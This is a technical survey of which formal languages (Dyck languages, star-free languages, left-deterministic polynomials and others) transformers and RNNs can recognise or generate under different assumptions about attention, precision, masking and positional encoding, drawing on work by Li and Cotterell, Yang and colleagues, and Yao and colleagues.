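Linguists have long been interested in Dyck languages because of the Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem. One can obtain any context-free language from some DYCK-$k$ by keeping only the strings that belong to a certain regular language and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string, possibly the empty one. In this sense, the Dyck languages contain all the nesting that context-free grammars can produce.

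Subject-verb agreement is an example of nesting in English. In "The cat that the dogs that the man owns chase is asleep", the verb "owns" agrees with "man", "chase" with "dogs" and "is" with "cat". If round brackets stand for singular and square brackets for plural, the nouns and verbs form the string ([()]), which has depth 3.

Such sentences are hard to understand, and Hewitt and colleagues cite corpus studies in which this kind of nesting, called centre-embedding, rarely exceeds depth 3. They therefore proposed DYCK-($k$,$D$) as a model of syntax that keeps nested dependencies, which can span long distances, but limits how many can be open at once. The limit is based on observations of sentences. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that discourse and narrative can nest more deeply.

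Hewitt and colleagues used these languages to study recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and update a memory of fixed size. They say a network generates a language if the language contains exactly the strings in which the network assigns every symbol a probability at or above some fixed threshold greater than zero. At fixed precision, a network with $d$ memory units has finitely many possible memory contents, so it can generate only regular languages. The general method of simulating a DFA uses about one unit per state, which would be about $10^{20}$ units for 100,000 kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of 3.

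Their own construction stores the list of open brackets directly, using a short binary code for each kind of bracket. For the same language, an LSTM needs only 150 units. In general, the number of units grows in proportion to $D \log k$. No method can do better by more than a constant factor, because there are $k^D$ possible lists after $D$ opening brackets and the network needs different memory contents for each.

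### Transformers and brackets

Hahn's 2020 paper on the limits of attention, which also covers PARITY, proves that transformers with leftmost hard attention cannot recognise DYCK-1. Circuit complexity gives another proof, because these transformers recognise only languages in AC⁰ and DYCK-1 is not in AC⁰. To see why, let $w$ be a string of a's and b's of length $n$. For any $m$ from 0 to $2n$, the string $a^n w b^m$ is balanced exactly when $w$ has $m-n$ more a's than b's. AC⁰ circuits for DYCK-1 could therefore find the number of b's in $w$ by trying every $m$, and so compute PARITY, which is not in AC⁰. Dyck languages of bounded nesting depth avoid this obstacle because they are star-free, and every star-free language is in AC⁰.

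Soft attention can recognize DYCK-1 with enough precision. In the averaging construction that Bhattamishra and colleagues use for counters, opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, so each position computes the depth divided by the number of symbols so far. Another layer can then check that this value is never negative and is zero at the end, which means the string is balanced. With a fixed number of bits of precision, the construction works for strings up to a length exponential in that number.

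The same kind of transformer, without positional encodings, has trouble at depth 2. Bhattamishra and colleagues judge a model by whether it predicts which symbols may come next. In DYCK-(1,2), a may be followed by another a, but aa may not. In a string of a's, every position averages identical vectors, so the model makes the same prediction everywhere. A start marker removes this obstacle, because the marker's share of the attention shrinks as the string grows. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found that trained networks with a start symbol reached 58.82% accuracy on long strings from DYCK-2, while networks without one failed completely.

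Yao and colleagues gave two constructions for DYCK-($k$,$D$) in 2021. One is a recogniser with $D+1$ layers of hard attention. In each of the first $D$ layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If an opening bracket meets a closing bracket of the same kind on its right, both become matched and later layers skip them. If the kinds differ, the transformer records an error. On ([]()), the first layer matches both inner pairs and the second matches the outer pair. The final layer checks that every bracket has a match and that no error was recorded.

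The other construction generates the language with only two layers:

1. The first layer computes the depth $d$ divided by the position, as in the construction for DYCK-1. Layer normalisation then removes the division by the position, leaving a vector whose angle is $\arctan\big(d/(D+2-d)\big)$. Each depth has a different angle.
2. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as its own. This is the innermost bracket that is still open, so it determines which closing bracket may come next. Another opening bracket is allowed if $d < D$.

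Yao and colleagues describe this as a soft-attention network, although the second-layer head that finds the open bracket uses hard attention. Both constructions encode position $i$ in a string of length $n$ as $i/n$, and use a number of bits that grows with $\log n$.

They also trained two-layer transformers to generate DYCK-($k$,$D$) for 16 combinations of $k$ and $D$, with up to 128 kinds of brackets and depth 15. On strings longer than those in training, the networks predicted closing brackets with more than 94% accuracy for every combination. These networks encoded each position as a single number proportional to it. On DYCK-(8,10), networks with the usual sine and cosine encodings or learned encodings did well at training lengths but failed on longer strings. High accuracy on closing brackets is weaker evidence than perfect recognition, because a network that gets a single symbol wrong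 can misjudge the whole string.

Yao and colleagues proved that in their hard-attention model the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to $\log n$, even for depth 2. This requirement depends on the details of the model. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in 2023 that transformers with strict masking and unique hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages, and therefore every DYCK-($k$,$D$), at fixed precision and without positional encodings. Their model breaks ties by a fixed rule, so a position can find the nearest suitable bracket by choosing the rightmost of several equally good candidates.

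Soft attention has no such rule. Li and Cotterell proved that under the same restrictions it recognises only left-deterministic polynomials, so it recognises no DYCK-($k$,$D$) with $D \ge 1$. Adding attention heads that attend only to the previous position makes $(ab)^*$ recognisable, but not $(a(ab)^*b)^*$.

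## Why soft attention at fixed precision recognises the left-deterministic polynomials

The theorem that rules out even $(ab)^*$ for soft attention is an exact characterisation, so it also guarantees suitable parameters for every language inside the class. Li and Cotterell prove that a language is a left-deterministic polynomial if and only if some transformer recognises it under five assumptions:

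- All parameters and intermediate results come from one finite set of numbers, $\mathbb{F}$ (fixed precision).
- Attention weights come from the softmax function (soft attention).
- Each position attends only to earlier positions (strict future masking).
- Nothing but the mask gives information about order (no positional encoding).
- The transformer computes its answer from the vector at an end marker, one position after the last symbol.

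The number of layers and the size of the vectors may depend on the language, but not on the input string. Both halves of the proof use LTL[P], the temporal logic whose only temporal operator is P ("at some earlier position"). LTL[P] defines exactly the left-deterministic polynomials.

### From a transformer to a formula

Since $\mathbb{F}$ is finite, each entry of each vector has finitely many possible values. For every entry and every value $f$ in $\mathbb{F}$, the proof constructs a formula that is true at a position exactly when the entry has the value $f$ there. The symbol at a position determines the input vector, so the formula for an input entry is an "or" over the symbols that produce $f$. In the feedforward step and the other operations on a single position, each output depends on a fixed number of inputs from a finite set, so the formula can list every combination of inputs that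 gives $f$.

Only in attention does the number of inputs grow with the string, and it does so in two sums. One is the denominator of the softmax, which adds up the exponentials of all the scores. Li and Cotterell explain the idea with the tiny number set {0, 1, ∞}, in which 1 + 1 is already ∞. The sum is then 0 if every term is 0, 1 if exactly one term is 1 and the others are 0, and ∞ in all other cases. To tell these cases apart, a formula only has to count earlier positions up to two:

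$$\text{at least one: } \mathbf{P}\,\varphi \qquad\quad \text{at least two: } \mathbf{P}(\varphi \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\varphi)$$

Further nesting gives "at least three" and so on, up to any fixed threshold. For larger number sets, an argument using automata also works. Suppose the transformer adds the terms from left to right and rounds after each addition. No term is negative, so the running total never falls, and it has finitely many possible values. An automaton that stores the total is therefore partially ordered, and LTL[P] formulas can define the states of every partially ordered automaton.

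There is a complication, because a score depends on two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. Li and Cotterell write this half of the proof in first-order logic with two variables, $x$ and $y$, whose quantifiers only range over earlier positions. "At least two" then becomes

$$\exists y < x\,\big(\varphi(y) \wedge \exists x < y\;\varphi(x)\big),$$

and the inner quantifier reuses $x$, so the formula has lost track of the position that attends. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, spell out the remedy in a second proof of the same half. The attending position has only finitely many possible vectors, so the formula can treat each of them as a separate case. Once that vector is fixed, the score depends on the other position alone.

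The second sum is the weighted sum of the information at the earlier positions. Its terms can be negative, so a running total could rise and fall, and the argument for the denominator no longer works. Rounding solves the problem. The weights add up to 1, and a weight that is not zero is at least the smallest positive number in $\mathbb{F}$. The number of nonzero weights is therefore at most

$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\text{smallest positive number in } \mathbb{F}} \right\rfloor$$

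if 1 is in $\mathbb{F}$. This number is the maximum attention span. In the 16-bit format common in machine learning hardware, where the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$, it is about 16.8 million. In the 32-bit format it is $2^{149}$, or about $7 \times 10^{44}$. However long the string is, the sum has at most $N_{\max}$ terms that matter, and a formula can determine it by counting how many positions contribute each possible term. The last step is an "or" over all the positive values that the transformer's output can take at the end marker, which gives a single formula for the whole transformer.

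Without this bound, soft attention could recognise MAJORITY, the language of strings with more b's than a's, which is not regular. A position could average +1 for every b and −1 for every a over a string of any length, and the sign of the average would decide whether the string is in the language. At fixed precision, the average becomes zero once the string is longer than the span.

The bound assumes that the weights still add up to about 1 after rounding. Some ways of computing the denominator violate this. In 32-bit arithmetic, a running total of ones stops growing at $2^{24}$, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. The weights would then stay at $2^{-24}$ however many there were, and the proof would not apply. Yang and colleagues avoid this by defining the denominator as an exact sum and rounding each weight down to a multiple of $2^{-s}$, so at most $2^s$ weights are nonzero.

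According to Yang and colleagues, translating a transformer into LTL[P] can make it exponentially larger, while the reverse translation increases the size only polynomially. For example, they note that a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. A formula for this language needs P nested $2^p$ deep, because a formula with P nested at most $K$ deep cannot separate $a^K$ from $a^{K+1}$.

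### Why the last symbol is out of reach

The same facts explain directly why these transformers cannot recognise LAST, the set of strings that end with b. In the first layer, the new vector at a position depends on the symbol there and on the numbers of earlier a's and b's, each counted only up to some threshold $T$. In the alternating string bababa…, both numbers are at least $T$ from position $2T+1$ onwards, so all the a's from there on have the same vector, and so do all the b's.

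The second layer takes these vectors as input. A few early positions may have vectors of their own, but after them only two vectors occur, one for a and one for b. The second layer can also count each of them only up to a threshold, so a little further on, its outputs also alternate between two vectors. The same happens in every later layer. In a long enough alternating string, the end marker therefore receives the same information whether the last symbol was an a or a b.

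Soft attention gives equal weight to positions with equal vectors, so it cannot favour the most recent one. The beginning of the string is different because the counts there are still below the threshold.

### From a formula to a transformer

For the other half of the proof, Li and Cotterell give each part of the formula its own entry in the transformer's vectors. The entry is 1 at the positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The input vectors already contain these entries for the single symbols. If $h$ and $h'$ are the entries for two formulas, a feedforward step can compute "not" and "and" as

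$$1 - h \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\; h + h' - 1).$$

Layer normalisation could distort these values. To prevent this, Li and Cotterell also store the negative of every entry, which makes the mean of each vector zero. If the vector also has an entry for the negation of each formula, its variance is the same at every position, so layer normalisation rescales every vector by the same constant.

Computing P ψ requires attention. Each position gives a score of 0 to the earlier positions where ψ is true and −∞ to the others. If ψ is true at $k$ earlier positions, each has weight $1/k$, and the weighted sum of their entries is 1, up to rounding errors that the feedforward step can correct. If ψ is true at no earlier position, attention averages only zeros and returns 0.

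This fails if $k$ is larger than $N_{\max}$. All the weights then round to zero, and the result is 0 although ψ has been true many times. Instead of assuming more precision, Li and Cotterell add a second layer:

1. Let $A$ be the result of the first attempt. It is 1 if between 1 and $N_{\max}$ earlier positions match, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let $B$ be "ψ and $A$". It is true at the second match, the third, and so on up to match number $N_{\max} + 1$, but at no later match, because $A$ has failed by then.
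3. Let $C$ be the result of attending to the earlier positions where $B$ is true. There are never more than $N_{\max}$ of these, so the weights do not vanish.
4. The value of P ψ is "$A$ or $C$".

If there is exactly one earlier match, $A$ is correct. If there are two or more, the second match is among the earlier positions and $B$ is true there, so $C$ is 1.

Li and Cotterell illustrate the repair with five positions and an attention span of 1, the smallest possible. Their example corresponds to the string babab, with ψ meaning "the symbol here is b". The table adds the end marker as a sixth position.

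| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | b | a | b | a | b | (end) |
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$, first attempt at P ψ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ = ψ and $A$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $C$, attention to positions with $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ or $C$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From position 4 onwards, each position splits its attention between at least two earlier b's, and the first attempt wrongly gives 0. $B$ is true only at the b in position 3, so every later position can attend to that b alone.

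Without the second layer, the transformer would make mistakes even on FIRST, whose formula is P(b and not P true). The part "not P true" should hold only at position 1. With a span of 1, the first attempt at "P true" also gives 0 at position 3, because two positions come before it. The transformer would then treat position 3 like position 1 and accept abb because of the b at position 3.

Each P takes two attention layers, whatever the span is. Extra precision may reduce the number of layers needed, but it never adds a language to the class, because the construction works even with a span of 1 and the upper bound holds for every finite set of numbers.

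The theorem also holds for average hard attention. In the construction, all the matching positions share the top score of 0, so soft and average hard attention give them the same weights. For the converse, a formula can identify a top-scoring position by checking that no available position has a higher score, and equal weights over too many positions round to 0 as before. Unique hard attention gives the same class if it always resolves ties to the left, as *Unique Hard Attention* points out, and a larger class if it resolves them to the right.

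### Reading the answer at the last symbol

The end marker matters because a transformer that instead computed its answer from the vector at the last symbol of the string could recognise LAST without attention. The input vector at that position already shows whether the symbol is a b.

One can determine exactly what this change adds. A formula of LTL[P] at the last position can test the symbol there and any left-deterministic condition on the symbols before it. The non-empty strings in a recognisable language therefore form a union

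$$\bigcup_{c \in \Sigma} L_c\, c,$$

in which each $L_c$ is a left-deterministic polynomial. (The empty string has no last symbol, so it needs a separate rule or a start marker.) This class contains all the left-deterministic polynomials, apart from the question of the empty string, and it contains LAST. But it doesn't contain the strings that end with ab, since $L_b$ would then have to be $\Sigma^*a$, which is not left-deterministic. Nor does it contain $(ab)^*$, for which $L_b$ would be $(ab)^*a$. The minimal DFA of that language still has a cycle between two states. The new class lies strictly between the left-deterministic and the unambiguous polynomials.

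Papers differ on this convention, often without comment. Yang and colleagues use Li and Cotterell's theorem to equate the languages of fixed-precision transformers with those of a temporal logic of the past, but they evaluate both the transformer and the logic at the last symbol. By their definitions, the formula "b" alone defines LAST, so their class is larger.

### Masks that include the current position

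According to Li and Cotterell, a transformer is strictly less expressive when its mask lets each position attend to itself. Their example is the language $bb\Sigma^*$. In a string that begins with bb, the first position can attend only to itself. The second averages two identical vectors, so it gets the same result. By induction, the first two positions have identical vectors in every layer.

If we read the transformer's answer at the last symbol, it must be the same for b and bb, so the transformer cannot recognise the language, which contains bb but not b. This conclusion does not follow if the input has an end marker, because the transformer's output at the next different symbol can depend on how many b's came before it.

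A stop is any symbol other than b, including the end marker. Each position attends equally to all positions up to and including itself, which gives the fraction of them that are stops. At the first stop in a string that begins with exactly $k$ b's, this fraction is $1/(k+1)$, which is 1 if $k = 0$, 1/2 if $k = 1$, and at most 1/3 if $k \ge 2$. The string therefore belongs to $bb\Sigma^*$ exactly when the fraction at its first stop is below 0.4. For very large $k$ the fraction rounds to zero, which doesn't affect this test.

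Further layers can test this without locating the first stop. A stop is low if its fraction is below 0.4 and high otherwise. The string is in the language exactly when some low stop has no high stop before it, because a low first stop has no stop before it and a high first stop comes before every low stop. A mask that includes the current position is enough for both parts of the test, with an extra layer for each part in case too many positions match.

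For example, in the string b, the first stop is the end marker, and its fraction is 1/2. In bb, that fraction is 1/3. In babbbb, the end marker has the low fraction 2/7, but the a at position 2 has the high fraction 1/2, so the transformer rejects the string.

The milder mask therefore excludes $bb\Sigma^*$ only if the transformer reads its answer at the last symbol. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on this language. The best one reached 100% accuracy with strict masking and 95.8% with the milder mask, where the average was 74.4%. Since suitable parameters exist for both masks, the difference probably comes from training.

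Under unique hard attention, a non-strict mask reduces expressive power even with an end marker. A head copies information from a single position instead of measuring a fraction of positions, so it produces the same result after one b as after two. *Unique Hard Attention* gives this loss as the reason for studying strict masks. Under soft attention, a start marker can recover the expressive power lost with a non-strict mask. If a position attends equally to the marker and to $k$ matching positions, the marker's weight is $1/(k+1)$, which lets the position count matches that include itself. Yang and colleagues combine a start marker with a non-strict mask.

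### Language models and (ab)*

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including the end marker, rather than accepting or rejecting a whole string. It computes these probabilities from the vector at the most recent symbol. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and of the end marker after them. A model generates a language if it gives nonzero probability to exactly the strings in that language.

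The May 2025 version of Li and Cotterell's paper extends the theorem to language models and states that "their expressivity matches that of transformer recognizers". Yet a very simple language model generates $(ab)^*$, which no recogniser of this kind accepts:

| Most recent symbol | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start marker) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
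| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The string abab has probability 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/8. Any string outside $(ab)^*$ starts with b, repeats a symbol or ends with a, so it has probability zero. The next-symbol probabilities depend only on the most recent symbol, so the transformer needs no attention. A similar table that allows the string to end only after b generates LAST.

A recogniser must accept or reject the entire string in one computation at the end. A language model multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, so a single forbidden step makes the whole product zero. The multiplication therefore checks every symbol against what came directly before it. Reading the recogniser's answer at the last symbol instead does not remove this difference, because the recogniser still cannot recognise $(ab)^*$.

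Li and Cotterell prove two theorems about language models, and both are consistent with this example. The first shows that LTL[P] formulas, evaluated at the most recent symbol, determine the probabilities of the next one. This limits the probabilities at each step, but not the language that results from multiplying them. The second shows that, for any partially ordered DFA, some transformer language model spreads its probability evenly over the symbols that the DFA allows next. This does not rule out other automata, and the DFA of $(ab)^*$ works even though it is not partially ordered. "Matches" is therefore correct for what the model can compute at a single position, but not for the languages it can generate.

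Li and Cotterell later worked with Yang, Svete and others on *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), which compares models that classify complete strings with models that generate them symbol by symbol. They find that, for soft attention at fixed precision, the generating models are strictly more expressive, even when compared only on which strings have nonzero probability. With unique hard attention that resolves ties to the right, the two kinds of model are equivalent.

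The December 2025 NeurIPS version of the theorem, Li and Cotterell's *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, adds "Fixed-Precision" to the title. Its abstract calls the model "a restricted idealization", whereas the May abstract said that it "more closely mirrors practical implementations". The new abstract still describes the equivalence with LTL[P] as exact. Neither abstract claims that language models match recognisers; that claim was in the May version's introduction.

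Generation extends the class only slightly. For each symbol $c$, let allow($c$) be the LTL[P] formula that is true at a position when $c$ has nonzero probability as the next symbol. Apart from a condition on the first symbol, the model generates a non-empty string exactly when the string satisfies

$$\neg \bigvee_{c \in \Sigma} \mathbf{P}\big(c \wedge \mathbf{Y}\,\neg\text{allow}(c)\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{Y}\,\text{allow}(\text{end}),$$

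where Y means "at the previous position". Every language that such a model generates is therefore definable with P and Y. This excludes $(a(ab)^*b)^*$, which P and Y cannot define.

The choice of languages also matters when comparing the theory with trained language models. Li and Cotterell chose LDP-1 and LDP-2, which are left-deterministic, and RDP-1. In RDP-1, the string may end only if an $a$ has occurred more recently than any $b_1$. If the alphabet has another symbol that leaves the state of the DFA unchanged, a long run of that symbol can prevent the model from determining which of the two came last, and the most recent symbol does not help. Recognisers and language models therefore have the same limits on these three languages, though they would have differed on LAST and $(ab)^*$.

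## Transformer models that match larger or different classes

Transformers with fixed precision, soft attention, strict future masking and no positional encoding recognise exactly the left-deterministic polynomials. If one of these assumptions changes, the resulting transformers may recognise another class in the chain, or a class outside it that contains some languages from a larger class but lacks others from a smaller one.

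### Nearest and farthest matches

Unique hard attention breaks ties between top-scoring positions by a rule that selects either the rightmost (nearest) or the leftmost (farthest) position. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that transformers with the rightmost rule recognise exactly the star-free languages.

LTL[S] defines the star-free languages, so one half of the proof only requires computing φ S ψ ("ψ was true at some earlier position, and φ has been true at every position since"). A single head can do this by giving a score of 1 to every earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and 0 to the rest, then copying the truth value of ψ from the position it selects.

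To see why this works, let $m$ be the nearest earlier position with a score of 1. Between $m$ and the current position, φ is always true and ψ is always false. If ψ is true at $m$, then φ S ψ is true. If ψ is false at $m$, then φ is also false there, so φ S ψ is false even if ψ is true further back. If no position has a score of 1, the head copies from a position where ψ is false, which is also correct.

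The table shows the computation of b S a on the string abcab. A position has a score of 1 if it holds any symbol other than b.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | c | a | b | (end) |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Rightmost rule selects | none | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Symbol there | | a | a | c | a | a |
| b S a | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
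| Leftmost rule selects | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the leftmost rule, every position after the first selects the a at position 1, so the head misses the c that breaks the sequence.

For the converse, a formula has to determine which vector a head copies. With one head per layer, the new vector at a position depends only on the old vector there and the vector the head copies. If $m$ vectors can occur in one layer, at most $m(m+1)$ can occur in the next. The extra 1 covers the first position, which has nothing to copy. Two symbols and an end marker give 3 input vectors, and at most 12, 156 and 24,492 vectors after one, two and three layers. These limits do not depend on the length of the string, so the theorem holds even if the transformer computes with exact real numbers.

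Now fix the vector at the attending position, so that every other vector has a definite score. For a vector $v$, let "higher" be true at positions whose vector has a higher score than $v$, and let "tied" be true at positions whose vector has the same score, including $v$ itself. The head copies $v$ exactly when one of these formulas is true:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rightmost rule:} &\quad \neg\mathbf{P}\,\text{higher} \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{tied}\;\mathbf{S}\;v)\\
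\text{leftmost rule:} &\quad \neg\mathbf{P}\,\text{higher} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{P}(v \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}\,\text{tied})
\end{aligned}$$

The second formula uses only P, so the leftmost rule gives no more than LTL[P], and *Unique Hard Attention* proves that it gives exactly LTL[P]. The paper also shows how rightmost heads can find the first match. One layer marks every match that has another match before it. The next layer attends to the only unmarked match, which is the first one, so the rule for ties no longer matters.

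The star-free theorem contradicts Yao and colleagues' proof that hard attention needs a growing number of bits for brackets of depth 2. Yang and colleagues report that a co-author of the proof told them one of its lemmas is false.

The theorem describes transformers of all depths together. For every $k$, Yang and colleagues show that transformers with $k+1$ layers of rightmost attention can recognise a language that no transformer with $k$ layers can. Their example is the set of strings over {a, b, c} that contain $k+1$ a's in a row, ignoring any c's.

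They also show that if the mask lets each position attend to itself, unique hard attention recognises exactly the star-free languages that are stutter-invariant, meaning that doubling a symbol never changes whether a string is in the language. LT-2, the language of strings that contain ab as adjacent symbols, is stutter-invariant. TWO, the language of strings with at least two a's, is not, because it contains aa but not a. This model therefore recognises LT-2 but not TWO, even though TWO belongs to the smallest class in the chain and LT-2, over a three-symbol alphabet, is not even an unambiguous polynomial.

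### Heads that look in both directions

Some transformers, such as BERT, let positions attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. This does not let the rightmost model recognise any more languages, since Yang and colleagues prove that transformers of this kind with any mixture of masks and tie-breaking rules still recognise only star-free languages.

If heads can attend only to later positions, the two rules exchange roles. The leftmost match is the nearest, and the leftmost rule gives the star-free languages. The rightmost rule selects the farthest match and gives the right-deterministic polynomials, the languages definable in LTL[F], provided the transformer's answer is read at the beginning of the string.

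No published theorem appears to match a transformer to the unambiguous polynomials, the second class in the chain. Li and Cotterell list the logic, automata and monoids that correspond to this class, but no transformer. However, the existing proofs can be combined to give one. Suppose that every head selects the farthest match, and that some heads search the earlier positions while others search the later ones. The formula for the first kind of head uses only P. The formula for the second kind is its mirror image,

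$$\neg\mathbf{F}\,\text{higher} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}(v \wedge \neg\mathbf{F}\,\text{tied}),$$

which uses only F. The transformer therefore recognises only languages of LTL[P, F], which are the unambiguous polynomials. Conversely, a head that gives a score of 1 to the positions where ψ is true can compute P ψ or F ψ, depending on the direction in which it searches. So this model recognises exactly the unambiguous polynomials.

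The model can recognise LAST, the strings that end with b, in two layers. In the first layer, each position checks whether any symbol of the string comes after it. In the second, the end marker checks for a b with no later symbol. The model cannot recognise LT-2, because no head can select the nearest match.

Fixed-precision soft attention also gives this class if it has heads for both directions and computes each sum exactly before rounding. A formula can then count later positions up to a threshold by nesting F, just as it counts earlier positions by nesting P.

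### Local attention

In local attention, each position can attend only to the last $k$ positions before it. Engineers use it mainly to save computation, which then grows linearly with input length instead of quadratically. Li and Cotterell (2026) prove that it can also let a fixed-precision soft-attention transformer recognise additional languages.

With $k = 1$, a head can attend to only the previous position. Attention weights add up to 1, so this position gets all the weight whatever its score. The head copies information from that position, which the operator Y describes.

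If every head in a transformer is of this kind, information moves one position to the right per layer, so after $L$ layers the end marker has received information about only the last $L$ symbols. Such transformers recognise exactly the languages of LTL[Y], which are the definite languages. A language is definite if, for some fixed $m$, membership depends only on the last $m$ symbols of a string, or on the whole string if it is shorter. LAST is definite, but FIRST, the set of strings that begin with b, is not. Every definite language is a right-deterministic polynomial and therefore an unambiguous polynomial.

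A transformer with both local heads of window 1 and ordinary global heads recognises exactly the languages of LTL[P, Y]. These include all the locally testable languages, because conditions on a string's beginning, its end and its substrings of a fixed length all have simple formulas:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| abc occurs as a substring | P(c ∧ Y(b ∧ Y a)) |
| the string begins with ab | P(b ∧ Y(a ∧ ¬P true)) |
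| the string ends with ab | Y(b ∧ Y a) |

LTL[P, Y] therefore contains LT-2 and $(ab)^*$, neither of which is an unambiguous polynomial. But it doesn't contain all the unambiguous polynomials. Li and Cotterell's example of a language it misses is

$$\{a,b,d\}^*\; a\; \{c,d\}^*$$

over the alphabet {a, b, c, d}. It is right-deterministic because the marker a does not belong to the block after it. A string without c's is in this language exactly when its last symbol other than d is an a. Reading such a string is like using a memory cell that a sets, b clears and d leaves unchanged. If many d's follow every a and b, then Y reaches only d's from the end of the string, and P cannot determine whether an a or a b came last. So LTL[P, Y] and the unambiguous polynomials are incomparable.

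A language is outside LTL[P, Y] exactly when its minimal DFA has two different states $p$ and $q$ for which there are nonempty strings $u$, $v$ and $x$ such that $u$ leads from $p$ to $q$, $v$ leads from $q$ back to $p$, and $x$ leads from each state to itself. In the example, these strings are a, b and d. The minimal DFA of $(ab)^*$ also has a cycle between two states, but a nonempty string that leads from the initial state back to itself begins with a, and one that does this for the other state begins with b, so no string can serve as $x$.

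The algebraic version of this test compares strings only between copies of the same element. For every nonempty string's element $e$ with $ee = e$, and all $x$ and $y$, the equation

$$(exeye)^\omega\, exe = (exeye)^\omega$$

has to hold. It is the equation for left-deterministic polynomials with $exe$ and $eye$ in place of $x$ and $y$. In the memory-cell language, it fails when $e$, $x$ and $y$ are the elements of d, a and b.

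Li and Cotterell prove that, for every $k > 1$, transformers with windows of size $k$ recognise strictly fewer languages than those with windows of size 1, with or without global heads. LAST illustrates this for windows of size 2. In an alternating string of a's and b's, every window contains one a and one b, except near the beginning. All a's have the same vector, and so do all b's, so a head cannot give more weight to the more recent symbol. The end marker therefore gets the same information whether the string ends with a or b.

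However, a narrow window may require more layers. A head with a window of $k$ can compute in one layer whether ψ was true at any of the last $k$ positions, while heads with a window of 1 may need $k$ layers. Positional information can also remove the difference between window sizes. If each position encodes its index modulo some $m \ge k$, a head can pick out the previous position within its window.

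Local heads also help language models. Yang and colleagues show in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* that without local heads, a language model with fixed-precision soft attention can generate $(ab)^*$ but not $(aab)^*$. For $(aab)^*$, the model has to predict $a$ after the first $a$ of each group and $b$ after the second, but the most recent symbol is $a$ in both cases. A local head solves this by copying the symbol before the most recent one.

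### Periodic positional encodings

A positional encoding can provide a transformer with the remainder a position leaves on division by some number, which for division by 2 shows whether the position is odd or even. In temporal logic, this corresponds to adding statements of the form "this position leaves remainder $r$ on division by $m$", which gives the logic LTL[P, MOD]. Jerad and colleagues prove that this logic defines exactly the languages that fixed-precision soft attention recognises with periodic rotary encodings.

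Rotary encodings rotate each vector that attention compares by an angle proportional to its position, so the score for two positions depends on their distance apart as well as on the vectors. If the angle per step is a fraction $a/m$ of a full turn, the rotation repeats every $m$ positions. A fixed-precision transformer cannot compute the total angle by multiplying the step by the position, because positions grow without limit. Jerad and colleagues therefore store the $m$ rotations in a table and look up each one by the position's remainder modulo $m$.

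To test a remainder, a head compares the current position with a start marker at position 0, whose rotation never changes. For even positions, let the angle be half a turn per step. The start marker then gets a score of $\cos(\pi i)$ from position $i$, which is 1 if $i$ is even and −1 if $i$ is odd. Every other position gets a score of 0. After multiplication by a large constant, the start marker receives all the weight at even positions and none at odd ones. For a general $m$, the constant score of the other positions lies between 1, which the marker gets at the right remainder, and the highest score it gets at any other remainder. (Position 1 has no other position to compare with, so it needs separate treatment.)

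A language belongs to LTL[P, MOD] exactly when, for some $k$, its minimal DFA is partially ordered when it reads $k$ symbols at a time, meaning that it never returns to a state it has left. For $(aa)^*$, $k = 2$ is enough because aa leads from each state to itself. The same $k$ works for $(ab)^*$ because ab leads from the initial state to itself, ba leads from the other live state to itself, and every other pair of symbols from either state leads to the dead state.

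LAST fails this condition for every $k$, because $b^k$ leads from the rejecting state to the accepting one and $a^k$ leads back. Periodic encodings therefore don't let these transformers recognize LAST, which belongs to the second-smallest class, although they do add $(aa)^*$, which is not star-free. Jerad and colleagues use the same method to exclude LT-2 over three symbols, with $a^k$ and $c^k$ as the two strings. LTL[P, MOD] is thus incomparable with both the unambiguous polynomials and the star-free languages.

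The class of languages a transformer recognizes depends on both its attention type and its position encoding. Yang and colleagues show that transformers with unique hard attention, and sine and cosine encodings whose angles are fractions of a full turn, recognize exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. These include $(aa)^*$ but not PARITY.

They also allow any positional encoding that takes finitely many values, even if these depend on the length of the string. One such encoding marks the middle position, which lets the transformer recognise the non-regular language of strings $\#a^m\#b^m\#$ without counting. It only has to check that the middle symbol is a #, with only a's between the first # and the middle and only b's between the middle and the last #.

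Conventional rotary encodings do not give LTL[P, MOD], because their rotations never repeat. One of their angles is 1 radian per position, which is not a rational fraction of a full turn. A head at position $i$ could use this angle to look for the previous symbol by giving position $j$ a score proportional to $\cos(i - 1 - j)$, which is highest at $j = i-1$. But some earlier positions score almost as high, since cos 6 is about 0.96, cos 44 is about 0.9998, and cos 710 differs from 1 by less than two billionths. In 32-bit arithmetic, cos 710 rounds to exactly 1, so the head cannot distinguish the previous symbol from the one 710 positions further back.

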